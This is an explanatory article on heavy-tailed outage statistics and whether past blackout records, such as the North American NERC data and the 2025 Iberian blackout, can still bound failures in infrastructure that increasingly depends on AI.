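# Whether past outage records can bound failures in infrastructure that depends on AI

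## The question and the statistics it depends on

Engineers, insurers and regulators rely largely on records of past failures to estimate the worst failure they should prepare for. Dam designers use storm records, insurers use past claims, and power companies use blackout logs. This method assumes that the causes of past failures will keep producing failures in much the same way. Power, communications, finance, transport and computing services increasingly run on large AI systems, leave decisions to them, or supply them with electricity and hardware. Researchers and officials disagree about whether the old records still apply to these services.

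Suppose a planner at a regional power company has to say how bad outages could get over the next thirty years. The planner has a log of every outage in the past thirty years that cut off at least 10,000 customers. There were 600, an average of twenty a year.

### Terms

The services just listed make up *AI-integrated infrastructure*. The planner's company is part of it if, for example, it forecasts demand with a commercial AI model and sells electricity to the data center where that model runs. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, uses "infrastructure integration" for a similar idea, the physical and functional coupling of AI systems into critical infrastructure.

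Most of the 600 outages are small. The *outage tail* is the rare, largest events in the record, together with the curve that describes how likely they are. Here the tail might be the six outages that each cut off more than a million customers. *Exceedance probability* is the chance that an event is larger than a stated size. Six outages out of 600 give an observed exceedance probability of 1 percent for a million customers. At twenty outages a year, that is about one such event every five years.

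A *power law* is a distribution in which the exceedance probability falls as a fixed power of size:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for sizes x of at least m

Here m is the size at which the tail begins and α, the fixed power, is the *tail exponent*. An outage ten times larger is a tenth as likely if the exponent is 1, a hundredth as likely if it is 2, and about a sixth as likely if it is 0.75, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, read the exponent off a graph with logarithmic axes, where a power-law tail is a straight line and the exponent is its steepness. Comparing exponents across papers can be misleading because papers differ in what they fit. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*,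 fit the probability density, whose exponent is one higher than the tail exponent, so a density exponent of 2 is a tail exponent of 1.

The choice of curve makes little difference for ordinary outages but a very large one for big outages. Suppose two analysts look at the planner's log and agree that half of all outages cut off more than 20,000 customers. One fits a thin-tailed (exponential) curve, on which the chance of an outage exceeding a given size halves with every further 10,000 customers. The other fits a power law with exponent 1, on which that chance halves each time the size doubles.

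| Outage larger than | Thin-tailed curve | Power law, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 customers | 71% | 67% |
| 20,000 customers | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 customers (10 times the smallest logged outage) | 1 in 512 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 customers (100 times) | 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ | 1 in 100 |

Half the outages affect between 10,000 and 20,000 customers, and in that range the two curves never differ by more than five percentage points. For outages affecting a million customers or more, one analyst expects six in a log of 600 and the other expects none in the lifetime of the universe. An exponent of 1 is not an extreme choice, since *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* gives that value for North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. A log of 600 outages would show which curve is more accurate at the sizes it contains, but the planner has to assume that the curve continues beyond the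 largest of them.

That assumption depends on another, *stationarity*, which means that the process producing failures stays the same over time. More years of data reduce the error of an estimate only while stationarity holds. A century of accurate flood readings is a poor guide to next year's flood if someone built a dam upstream last year.

Two more terms describe how failures grow. *Coupling* is a link through which trouble in one system affects another. An expert interviewed for *Expert Assessment* had seen data centers ask for a direct gas connection, which could turn a gas shortage into a computing outage. In a *common-mode failure*, several components fail together because they share a cause. For example, two backup generators might both fail to start because the same faulty software controls them, even though neither generator affects the other. The distinction matters for remedies,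 because cutting the cable between the generators would not prevent this failure, while buying the second one from a different maker might.

### Three meanings of a bound

A bound on future failures could mean a largest possible size, a ceiling on the yearly probability of exceeding some size, or an expected yearly loss. Each requires quite different evidence.

For more than 75 years, American engineers designed dams and nuclear plants around probable maximum precipitation, officially defined as the greatest rainfall physically possible for a given place, area and duration. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), nobody has yet made a compelling case that rainfall has an upper bound, and storms have exceeded the estimates.

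An outage cannot affect more customers than a company has, but once duration counts too, the cap is far beyond anything experienced. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) uses outage logs from five American utilities, and its calculations required a maximum. As a rough estimate, Ahmad and Dobson assumed a blackout of every customer for a month, or 43,830 minutes per customer. That is 53 times the worst event in any of the five logs, which came to 820 minutes per customer, and about 2,800 times the worst event on record for the most urban utility. They also thought it unlikely that the largest possible blackout had already happened. A cap of this kind comes almost entirely from reasoning about the system, not from the outage record.

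The National Academies committee abandoned the idea of a maximum rainfall. It recommended defining the limit as the depth of rain that has an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded in a specified climate period. This definition allows for worse events and states how often to expect them, but someone has to choose the probability. The committee put the yearly chance of exceeding current estimates between one in ten thousand and one in ten million. It calculated that a chance of one in ten thousand at each of the more than 16,000 high-hazard dams in the United States would expose roughly two dams a year to catastrophic failure. For a planner, risk also accumulates over time. An outage with a 1 percent chance each year has a 26 percent chance of happening at least once in thirty years.

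An insurer would want to know the expected, or average, yearly loss before setting a premium. With heavy tails, this can be the hardest of the three requests to meet. The average size of an outage equals the area under the exceedance curve. On a power law with exponent 1, each tenfold range of outage sizes adds the same area, so the range from 10,000 to 100,000 customers adds as much as the range from 100,000 to a million, and the total grows without limit. The average is infinite whenever the exponent is 1 or less, so in practice the answer depends on where the analyst puts the cap. In the planner's example, the same log gives an average outage of about 56,000 customers with a cap of one million and about 79,000 with a cap of ten million.

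Ahmad and Dobson calculated how much data is needed to estimate an average that a cap makes finite. Three of their five utilities had exponents below 1. For one of these, estimating the yearly minutes lost in large outages to within about 10 percent would take about 160,000 large outages, or about 1,200 years of records at that utility's rate. For the urban utility, how long a planner would have to wait depends on the curve assumed for the tail. The estimate would take 18,000 large outages, or about 445 years, if the tail is a capped power law, but only 800, or about 20 years, if it follows a capped lognormal curve, which bends downward at large sizes.

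Their remedy is to average the logarithms of the outage sizes, which gives the tail exponent directly. The average is stable after about 200 large outages, which the five utilities record in one and a half to five years. It works well for tracking whether a grid is getting better or worse. But an insurer pays claims in money, and cannot determine how much to hold from an average logarithm.

### What AI may have added

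The argument for doubting old records is that systems are now linked in ways that were rare or absent when most of the outages happened. The links that come up repeatedly are shared models, concentrated computing and decisions at machine speed. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, discusses all three. The board is the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole.

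Shared models are the clearest route to common-mode failure. If many banks build on the same few pre-trained models, they hold similar positions and react to a shock in similar ways, even if they owe each other nothing. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes a monoculture, in which one model spreads across critical infrastructure, from a case in which different models fail together. Using two vendors may not prevent the second kind of failure, because their models can have the same weakness.

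When computing is concentrated, many services run on the machines and networks of the same few companies. An executive at the insurer Allianz Commercial (2026) calls this "monopoly risk", meaning that one technical or cyber failure at a provider could have global effects. Cecchetti and colleagues add that switching costs make it hard to leave a provider in trouble. They also describe how a failure in an AI system that controls a power grid or telecom network could paralyse digital payments and trading, and so cause a financial crisis.

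Machine-speed decisions leave people less time to intervene. Financial markets already have a record of this in flash crashes, sudden price collapses that automated trading triggers or worsens. That record is fairly reassuring so far, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. But Cecchetti and colleagues worry that AI will speed up the rest of the financial system, beyond high-frequency trading.

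None of this is a measurement. The paper ranks eleven existing features of AI by importance, with concentration second, uniformity third and speed fifth, but the ranking is the judgment of its four authors, who state that their table of risks omits intensity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) concerns far larger catastrophes, but its point that an initial failure, its spread and the breakdown of a safeguard each need separate evidence also applies here. A shared model is a reason to expect that failures could coincide, but estimating how many customers would lose service, and for how long, requires other evidence.

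### The two positions

On one view, past outage records no longer describe today's infrastructure. In 2024, 13 percent of EU companies outside finance reported using some form of AI, up from 8 percent a year earlier, according to figures in Cecchetti and colleagues. Nearly all of a thirty-year log therefore predates this dependence on AI. A failure that spread through a shared model would have no precedent in the log, and a longer log would only add more years from before AI. Some researchers call extreme events that come from a separate mechanism "dragon kings", which *Dragon-kings* (2012) defines as events outside the population to which the smaller ones belong. The BIS, the bank for central banks, makes a broader point, not specific to AI, that widespread accidental outages have become more important and can lead to systemic risk as critical infrastructures depend more on one another.

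The opposing view is that infrastructure has always changed, and that its failure statistics stayed useful because repair and learning changed with it. A grid model called OPA illustrates this. In the version in *Resilience and performance of the power grid* (2020), demand grows by about 2 percent a year and pushes the lines toward their limits. After each blackout the simulated operators upgrade the lines that failed or overloaded, and they add generating capacity when the margin over demand gets small. Growth and upgrades offset each other, and the grid stays close to its critical capacity year after year. A log of its blackouts could therefore remain a fair guide to later ones, even though demand and equipment keep changing.

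Real data give this view some support. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) cites work by Hines and colleagues on American blackouts between 1984 and 2006, which found that large blackouts did not become less frequent despite efforts to prevent them. Safeguards seem to have only kept pace with the strain on the grid. The survey also cites a warning that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could raise the risk of large ones.

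Marguinaud and Guasch, two experts interviewed for Insurance Business' *How AI-fueled cyberattacks could drive a new wave of risk clustering*, think AI could accelerate a systemic cyber event but is unlikely to be its only trigger. They think diversification and resilience matter more. Cecchetti and colleagues have concerns about AI but allow that it may help analysts run scenarios and estimate the probability of rare events.

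Both views appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, which covers a week of unrelated failures at large companies and government agencies. Raj Rajarajan, who directs a cybersecurity institute in London, expects more such incidents as AI spreads, partly because much of today's digital infrastructure was not built for AI's computing demands. Senator Mark Warner saw good reason to believe the disruptions were side effects of efforts to make systems safer. Microsoft said AI did not cause the company's outage, so the week is weak evidence for either view.

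The disagreement is about whether learning from past failures can prepare a system for a kind of failure that has not happened yet. In the OPA model, a line is upgraded only after a blackout has strained it. That works when failures are frequent and each one exposes the weak part. But a link that has never failed does not get repaired, and if its first failure is very large, the learning comes too late to help the planner. Defenders of using past outage records can answer that engineers also learn from tests, near misses and other industries, none of which the model includes.

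Even if past outage records still apply, they give a planner at most an upper limit on the probability of failure, and the problem with averages remains. Future failures won't necessarily be larger if the records no longer apply, because better monitoring could have made them too pessimistic.

Water engineers have had a similar dispute. After a group of researchers declared stationarity dead in 2008 because of human-caused climate change, *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* questioned whether it was dead or had only become secondary. The National Academies' definition of extreme rainfall handles the dispute in a practical way by including the words "for a specified climate period", which tie each estimate to the conditions it assumes. A planner could likewise state, next to an outage probability, which providers, models and degree of automation it assumes.

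## What blackout records show about the largest events

The best-documented record of large blackouts comes from North America. American utilities must notify the government when an uncontrolled failure cuts off 300 megawatts (MW) of demand for more than 15 minutes. That is the average use of about 90,000 customers. They must also report when more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour, and in several other cases. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) published a list of these events. Several research groups have fitted curves to this list since 2000, and all found a heavy tail.

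### The North American record

In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) used the reports from 1984 to 2006. They measured each blackout by the power customers lost and the number of customers affected, and ignored durations because those entries were too unreliable. They treated the Eastern and Western interconnections separately. An interconnection is a group of synchronized power systems, so trouble in one part can spread through the whole.

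The Western data are cleaner. For four of the largest Western blackouts, the researchers replaced the size in the NERC list with a larger figure from later investigations, because utilities file their first reports in a hurry. They then tried a range of starting sizes for the tail and kept the one that gave the closest power-law fit. The Western tail starts at 260 MW and contains 102 blackouts, with an exponent for lost power of 0.98 ± 0.10. The exponent for customers affected is 0.92, based on 70 blackouts. The Eastern exponent for lost power is lower, at 0.82, but a power law fits those data poorly.

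About 243 of every 1,000 Western blackouts exceed 1,000 MW, and 18 exceed 10,000 MW. At five blackouts a year, one above 10,000 MW happens about every 11 years. That estimate comes from 22 years of data, which would contain only about two such events.

The same paper compares the total risk, defined as probability times cost, from medium blackouts (100 to 1,000 MW) and large ones (above 1,000 MW). If bigger blackouts also last longer, so that cost rises with the 1.5 power of the megawatts lost, large blackouts carry 700 units of risk and medium ones 60. If cost is proportional to the megawatts lost, the figures are 8 and 3. The second assumption may be closer to the truth, because *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found no significant correlation between size and duration in 223 blackouts above 300 MW. Large blackouts carry more risk under either assumption,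 but perhaps less than three times as much rather than nearly twelve times.

The estimate is also sensitive to the addition of a single extreme event. When Carreras and colleagues added a blackout of the entire Western interconnection (about 150,000 MW), which has never happened, the estimated risk from large blackouts doubled under the second assumption and rose almost fivefold under the first.

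Hines and colleagues also found that large blackouts had not become less frequent, even though utilities had installed much better control and monitoring equipment over the period. They scaled every blackout to the electricity demand of 2000, so a 300 MW blackout in 1984 counts as 498 MW. This scaling makes a decline easier to find because it enlarges older blackouts. Even so, the median number of blackouts above 300 scaled megawatts rose from 11 a year in 1984–1995 to 17 a year in 1996–2006. Excluding hurricanes, ice storms and other extreme natural events, it rose from 9 to 13.

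More blackouts in the records don't necessarily mean that blackouts became more common, because utilities may have got better at reporting the smaller ones. It is also hard to tell from the records whether the very largest blackouts were growing, because the size of the biggest one varies so much from year to year.

Estimates of the tail exponent differ quite a lot, even between analyses of nearly the same list:

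| Analysis | Years | Measure | Tail starts at | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, North America | 1984–2002 | Power lost | Not stated | 1 |
| Carreras and colleagues, West | 1984–2006 | Power lost | 260 MW | 0.98 |
| Carreras and colleagues, North America | 1984–2006 | Power lost | 850 MW | 1.16 |
| Hines and colleagues, North America | 1984–2006 | Power lost, scaled to 2000 | 1,012 MW | 1.2 |
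| Carreras and colleagues, North America | 1984–2006 | Customers | 90,000 | 0.82 |
| Hines and colleagues, North America | 1984–2006 | Customers, scaled to 2000 | 291,000 | 1.14 |

Much of the difference seems to come from where each analysis starts the tail. In the scaled data, the exponent is 0.90 when the tail starts at 300 MW, 0.97 at 500 MW and 1.19 at about 1,000 MW, so the curve gets somewhat steeper as blackouts get larger. A small change in the exponent makes a large difference when a planner extrapolates beyond the record. With an exponent of 1.2, Hines's team put the 100-year North American blackout at 186,000 MW, about three times the largest in their data. With an exponent of 1.15, it is 233,000 MW.

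### Why the tail is heavy

The best-known explanation is self-organized criticality. As sand falls on a pile one grain at a time, the slope steepens until it is close to sliding. From then on, a single grain can set off a slide of almost any size, and the slides keep the slope near that steepness. The OPA grid model works on this principle, with growing demand in place of falling sand.

Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, accept the power law but dispute this explanation. They argue that in a system like the sandpile, the waiting times between events should follow an exponential distribution, and the North American list has too many long gaps between blackouts to fit one. They also found that roughly 30 percent of blackouts happened in July and August, although earlier work had found no seasonal pattern.

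Carreras and colleagues replied that random triggers produce the same excess of long gaps if their average rate drifts slowly over the years. They added that the timing of triggers is separate from how the system responds to them. The second point seems right, since a sandpile can still reach a critical state when the sand falls in bursts.

But the reply only removes an objection, and there is little direct evidence for the theory. If upgrades keep the grid near a critical point, a blackout should influence later ones for years. The Hurst exponent measures this kind of memory, with 0.5 meaning none and higher values meaning that blackouts are positively correlated over long periods. For the amount of power lost, it is 0.60 in the East and 0.46 in the West. So there is a slight sign of memory in the East, where the power law fits badly, but none in the West, where it fits well.

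Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, propose a simpler explanation, which is that blackouts vary so much in size because cities do. In their model every node of the grid is a city, and city sizes follow a power law. One line fails and its power shifts to other lines, some of which overload and fail in turn, until the grid may split into islands. An island that cannot generate enough power has to cut off customers. When city sizes follow a power law, the largest city tends to dominate the total, so in the biggest blackouts the shortage is roughly a fixed fraction of one city's demand. The chance that a blackout S affects more than x customers is then

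P(S > x) ≈ C x^−α

where α is the exponent for city sizes. Everything else, including the layout of the grid and how heavily operators load the lines, affects only C.

Nesti's team found that the two exponents match within their uncertainties, at 1.37 ± 0.08 for American cities and 1.31 ± 0.08 for American blackouts from 2002 to 2018. In simulations, the heavy tail in blackout sizes disappeared when they replaced the power law for city sizes with a thin-tailed distribution. A model of the real German grid didn't produce a power law, which they attribute to its small size (under 600 nodes) and its fixed set of cities. But at both load levels for which they give figures, at least 90 percent of the simulated blackouts involved a single split of the grid, which supports another part of the theory.

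The match is suggestive, but it depends partly on the dataset and on where the tail starts, since the older customer data give exponents of 0.82 and 1.14. Storms are another difficulty, because a hurricane can destroy lines across a whole region without any cascade. Of the 15 largest North American blackouts from 1984 to 2006 that Hines and colleagues list, ten came from hurricanes, ice storms or other bad weather and five were cascading failures. City sizes might still affect the result, because a storm that hits a large city cuts off more people, but that mechanism would differ from the one in the model.

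Hartmann and colleagues discuss a third candidate, highly optimized tolerance, in which the heavy tail comes from good engineering under a limited budget. Operators protect the places where they expect trouble, which prevents many failures but still allows very large ones where trouble seemed unlikely. In an earlier test on data from the western United States, the theory matched the data for power lost but not for customers affected. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet fully explain the power laws, and that several causes could contribute at once.

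These explanations have different consequences for using the record today. If city sizes set the exponent, new technology should not change it, because AI does not quickly move people between cities. Nesti's team argue that even several simultaneous initial failures would change only C. The curve would keep its shape, but doubling C would double the chance of exceeding any large size. The argument assumes that demand follows population, but a large data center can need a great deal of power with hardly any residents nearby.

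If self-organized criticality is right, the distribution of blackout sizes will keep its shape only as long as upgrades keep pace with the strain on the grid. Highly optimized tolerance is the least reassuring of the three explanations for a planner worried about AI, because no one has built protection against failures they didn't expect.

### What stayed stable and what is missing

The argument for trusting the record doesn't depend on any of these theories. Between 1984 and 2018, American utilities computerized their control rooms, and power sold in wholesale markets began to travel much longer distances, yet the sizes of the largest blackouts remained heavy-tailed throughout. Countries with very different grids have heavy tails too. Exponents that Hartmann's team collected from earlier studies are about 0.6 for New Zealand and Sweden, 0.7 for Norway and 0.8 for China, after subtracting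 1 to convert them from density exponents. Newer utility data look similar, with exponents below 1 at three of Ahmad and Dobson's five utilities.

This is good evidence that large blackouts will remain far more common than a thin-tailed curve would suggest, but weaker evidence for any particular number. Most of the North American analyses use overlapping years, so they agree partly because they count the same blackouts. Their exponents still range from 0.82 to 1.31. The probability that a blackout in the tail exceeds 100 times the size where the tail starts is 2.3 percent with the first exponent and 0.24 percent with the second. Even if the exponent were stable, calculating a yearly probability would also require knowing how many blackouts to expect each year.

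The list has gaps too. Of the 856 separate events that Hines and colleagues identified, 102 were voluntary cuts or voltage reductions and 207 had no recorded size. The list has no entries from March to November 1998, which they treat as an error in data collection. Many other entries gave a size in megawatts or in customers but not both, so the researchers estimated the missing figure from the national average of about 300 customers per megawatt. As the grid grows, a fixed reporting threshold also captures events that are smaller relative to the grid.

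Even the size of a famous blackout can be in doubt. Hines's team put the Western blackout of August 1996 at 12,500 MW, while Weron and Simonsen give 30,390 MW, which is also the Western maximum in the corrected data. The choice barely changes the exponent, because the fit uses the logarithm of each size and this is one of 102 blackouts. It would matter much more to an insurer, because if cost rises with the 1.5 power of size, the larger figure makes the blackout almost four times as costly.

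Carreras and colleagues point out that neither main interconnection has ever blacked out completely or almost completely, and that the data cannot show whether such a blackout is too rare to have happened yet or extremely unlikely to happen at all. They also warn that utilities often leave out the largest events when they calculate reliability figures, sometimes only because those events don't fit the curve the analyst assumed.

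### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

A blackout can surprise a planner by its mechanism or its size. An outage with a new mechanism may be ordinary in size, and a hurricane, which is a familiar cause, may produce the largest outage on record. The blackout of 28 April 2025, when continental Spain and Portugal lost all power, is a useful test because it happened long after the American data ended.

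In March 2026, a panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published its final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The report describes the blackout as the first of its kind and the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. The new feature was a cascade driven by high voltage. Part of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, does no useful work but affects voltage, which rises when equipment absorbs too little of it. In Spain, generators that shut down because of high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and shut down more generators.

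The Iberian grid collapsed in less than half a minute. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), Spain lost 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57, another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe's, and by 12:33:21 its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but they are designed for a shortage of power and could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

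The panel found several causes. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants didn't provide the voltage control that the rules required. Operators had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, and only about 58 percent of that capacity was connected at 12:32. Spain also allowed the voltage on its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, so there was little margin before plants disconnected. None of these causes involves AI. They are the kind of gradual change in equipment and practice that people who trust past records expect those records to account for.

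The blackout in Spain and Portugal was within the range of the North American data in both megawatts lost and restoration time. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Power Peak Digest, for a total of about 31,500 MW. This is close to the larger figure for the Western American blackout of 1996 and a little over half the 57,669 MW that Hines and colleagues give for the blackout of 2003. A blackout of more than 31,500 MW happens somewhere in North America about once every 12 years, according to their curve. Digital Substation reported that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

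Both countries lost 100 percent of their demand in the blackout, the largest loss possible as a share of the system. A European planner's 20-year log would have contained nothing as severe. The yearly rate from the American curve can't be applied directly, because it comes from a much larger grid. The planner could have learned from the curve that blackouts of this size happen, but not how the next one would start.

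A log of smaller incidents would not have contained that hint either. According to the panel's chapter on incident classification, reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spanish voltage stayed above 110 percent of its reference value for 16 seconds. European rules count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the condition that brought down the grid did not count. The power oscillations earlier that day did not meet any reporting criterion.

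Engineers might have seen the danger by studying the physics. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a method that simulates possible next events, such as the loss of one more plant, and calculates whether voltage would reach the level at which other plants disconnect. In tests on five simulated grids, the method flagged every event that caused a second plant to disconnect within the time its protection takes to act. One of the five grids was built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, so the test shows that the method works once engineers know what to look for. Engineers elsewhere now have reason to check for high voltage, because an ENTSO-E panel also blamed it for a blackout in North Macedonia, as Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026.

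The Iberian blackout also stopped almost exactly at the French border. France lost only 7 MW, and the rest of the European grid kept running after the lines across the Pyrenees disconnected. The size of every blackout in these records reflects limits of this kind, because electrical failures can cascade only through electrical connections. A fault in software shared by grid operators in several countries could affect all of them without such a connection.

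## How far a failure record can be extrapolated

To estimate outages larger than any on record, a planner has to make assumptions about events that nobody has seen. Stronger assumptions make the estimate more precise but also more likely to be wrong, because the record can't confirm them.

### What counting alone can show

The weakest useful assumption is that outages are exchangeable, meaning that their sizes are equally likely to arrive in any order. If a log contains n outages, all of different sizes, then after one more outage the largest of the n + 1 is equally likely to be any of them. The next outage therefore has a 1/(n + 1) probability of being larger than all the others. For the regional planner with 600 outages in thirty years, that probability is 1 in 601.

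By the same reasoning, if another 600 outages happen over the next thirty years, the largest of all 1,200 is as likely to be a new one as an old one. So a company that prepares only for its worst past outage has a 50 percent chance of a worse one within thirty years, even if nothing about its grid changes. Counting outages isn't enough to estimate how much worse it would be. If outage sizes follow a power law with exponent 1, an outage that breaks the record has a 1 in 10 chance of being at least ten times as large as the old record.

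Past records can also give an upper limit on the rate of a failure that has never happened. If such failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). That chance drops to 5 percent when λT is about 3, so the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/T. Twenty years without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 0.15 a year, or one failure about every seven years. Lowering the limit to one failure a century would require about 300 years without a failure.

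A year without failures is evidence about a system only if the system was in use that year. If a company installed an AI system in its control room two years ago and it has not failed since, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.5 a year, which rules out very little. Pooling records from similar companies can help. Fifteen companies with twenty clean years each have 300 company-years of evidence, which is enough if their failures are independent. But if all fifteen rely on the same model, one fault could stop them all on the same day, and they have only twenty years of evidence about that fault.

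Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, get a similar result with a Bayesian method, in which an observer updates a starting belief about the failure rate. If the observer starts out knowing nothing, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After twenty years without a failure, the chance of one in the next twenty is 50%. An observer who starts out more confident gets a higher probability of survival, but most of that confidence comes from the starting belief. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours has to believe in that median before testing begins.

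### Extending a fitted curve

To estimate the chance of an outage far larger than any on record, a planner has to fit a curve to past outages and extend it. If the curve is a power law with exponent α, fitted to k events in the tail, the standard error of the exponent is about α/√k. With 100 events and an exponent of 1, the standard error is about 0.1, close to the error Carreras and colleagues reported for 102 Western blackouts.

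At 100 times the size where the tail starts, an exponent of 1 gives an exceedance probability of 1 percent. Lowering or raising the exponent by one standard error gives 1.6 or 0.63 percent, which differ by a factor of about 2.5. At 1,000 times the starting size, the factor is 4. Many planners could tolerate errors of that size, but the standard error covers only sampling error and assumes that the power law is right and continues to hold at larger sizes. In the scaled North American data, moving the start of the tail from 300 to about 1,000 MW changed the exponent by almost three times this standard error.

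Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect that a curve will continue beyond the record. For many different processes, the largest event of each year approximately follows a single family of curves, the generalized extreme value distribution, which has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), which concerns France, gives the range of values each shape allows. When ξ is negative, the largest possible value is μ − σ/ξ. For example, yearly maximum temperatures with a location of 38°C, a scale of 2 and a shape of −0.2 could never exceed 48°C.

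When the shape parameter ξ is zero or positive, there is no upper limit. A power-law tail has ξ = 1/α, which is always positive, so a heavy-tailed fit to blackout data cannot give a largest possible size.

A nuclear plant that loses its grid supply depends on emergency power, so designers need to know how long such a loss could last. *The power law character of off-site power failures*, by Arul, Senthil Kumar and colleagues, extrapolates from less than two decades of data from three Indian plants: the Tarapur station, the Madras station at Kalpakkam, and a test reactor also at Kalpakkam.

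They first gave a reason to expect a heavy tail. Equipment that fails often tends to be quick to repair, while rare failures take longer to fix. They assumed that repair rates are proportional to failure rates, and that failure rates vary between components according to a gamma distribution. The chance that a loss of power lasts longer than t is then

P(T > t) = 1 / (1 + t/θ)^k

where θ is a constant. For long losses this is a power law with exponent k. The yearly maxima then follow a Fréchet distribution, the heavy-tailed member of the extreme value family, and the most likely maximum over n years grows in proportion to n^(1/k).

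Arul and colleagues' fits suggest that a 20-hour loss is likely within 15 years at Tarapur, 50 years at the test reactor and 100 years at the Madras station. They attribute the shorter times at Tarapur and the test reactor to more recorded failures of the plants' own distribution equipment. The 15-year figure is within the length of the records, but the 100-year figure is at least five times as long as the records. Extrapolating that far makes the result depend heavily on the exponent, k. Going from 20 years to 100 multiplies the most likely maximum by 5 if k is 1, by 7.5 if k is 0.8, and by 3.8 if k is 1.2. Arul and colleagues call their results "indicative only" and would have preferred a method that includes a maximum duration. Their estimate is still more useful to a designer than the longest loss in the log, but nobody can check the 100-year figure for decades.

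### If outages grow, and what they cost on average

AI could make outages larger without changing the shape of the curve. If every outage doubles in size, an outage now exceeds x whenever it would previously have exceeded x/2. On a power law,

P(2X > x) = P(X > x/2) = 2^α × P(X > x)

so the chance of exceeding an old threshold rises by a factor of 2 if the exponent is 1, and by 1.7 if it is 0.75. The planner's thin-tailed curve reacts much more strongly. On that curve, doubling every outage raises the chance that one exceeds 100,000 customers from 1 in 512 to 1 in 16. A planner who already uses a heavy tail has less to fear from a general increase in size.

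A general increase would also be easy to notice. With an exponent of 1, the planner would soon record about 40 outages a year above 10,000 customers instead of 20, provided that the power law also holds somewhat below that size. A new cause that produces only very large outages is much harder to detect. Suppose a shared fault adds one outage above a million customers every twenty years. The planner would then expect 2.5 such outages in a decade instead of 2, a difference too small for any statistical test to detect in that time.

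Averages are harder still, because some real losses have exponents well below 1, where the average depends on the assumed maximum. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives an exponent of 0.4 for nuclear accidents, which means a single accident makes up about 60 percent of the total. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), this affects insurers and banks because Expected Shortfall, a regulatory measure equal to the average loss in the worst cases, can be infinite, and no company can hold an infinite reserve.

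Real losses do have a limit, even if it is very high. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, developed a method for this situation. Let L be the smallest size that counts and H the largest possible. They replace each size Y with

φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

which is nearly equal to Y for small events but grows without limit as Y approaches H. With a minimum of 10,000 customers and a cap of a million, an outage of 100,000 becomes about 105,000, and one of 900,000 becomes 2.3 million. The transformed sizes have no upper limit, so an analyst can fit their tail with extreme value theory. Reversing the transformation then gives an average for the real, capped sizes, known as the shadow mean.

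If the transformed sizes follow a power law with exponent 1, the planner's shadow mean is about 50,000 customers with a cap (H) of one million and 73,000 with a cap of ten million. With an exponent of 0.75, the same caps give 85,000 and 174,000. The method makes the average finite without crudely truncating the curve, but the average still depends on H, and more strongly when the exponent is lower.

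The method works best where the cap, H, is easy to defend. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which applies it to pandemics, H is the world's population. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) finds that, for wars with at least 145,000 deaths, the shadow standard deviation is three times that of the recorded deaths. The records understate the spread because the worst possible wars have not happened. An insurer of outages could use the method, but would have to argue for a cap and show how changing it affects the premium.

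### When the process changes

All these calculations assume stationarity. An analyst who doubts that assumption can let the curve's parameters change over time. In an extreme value model, the location parameter might follow a straight line, μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t, or the scale parameter might grow with the number of data centers on the grid. The analyst estimates the trend together with the other parameters, then calculates the curve for a future year. The size of a hundred-year outage then depends on the year chosen.

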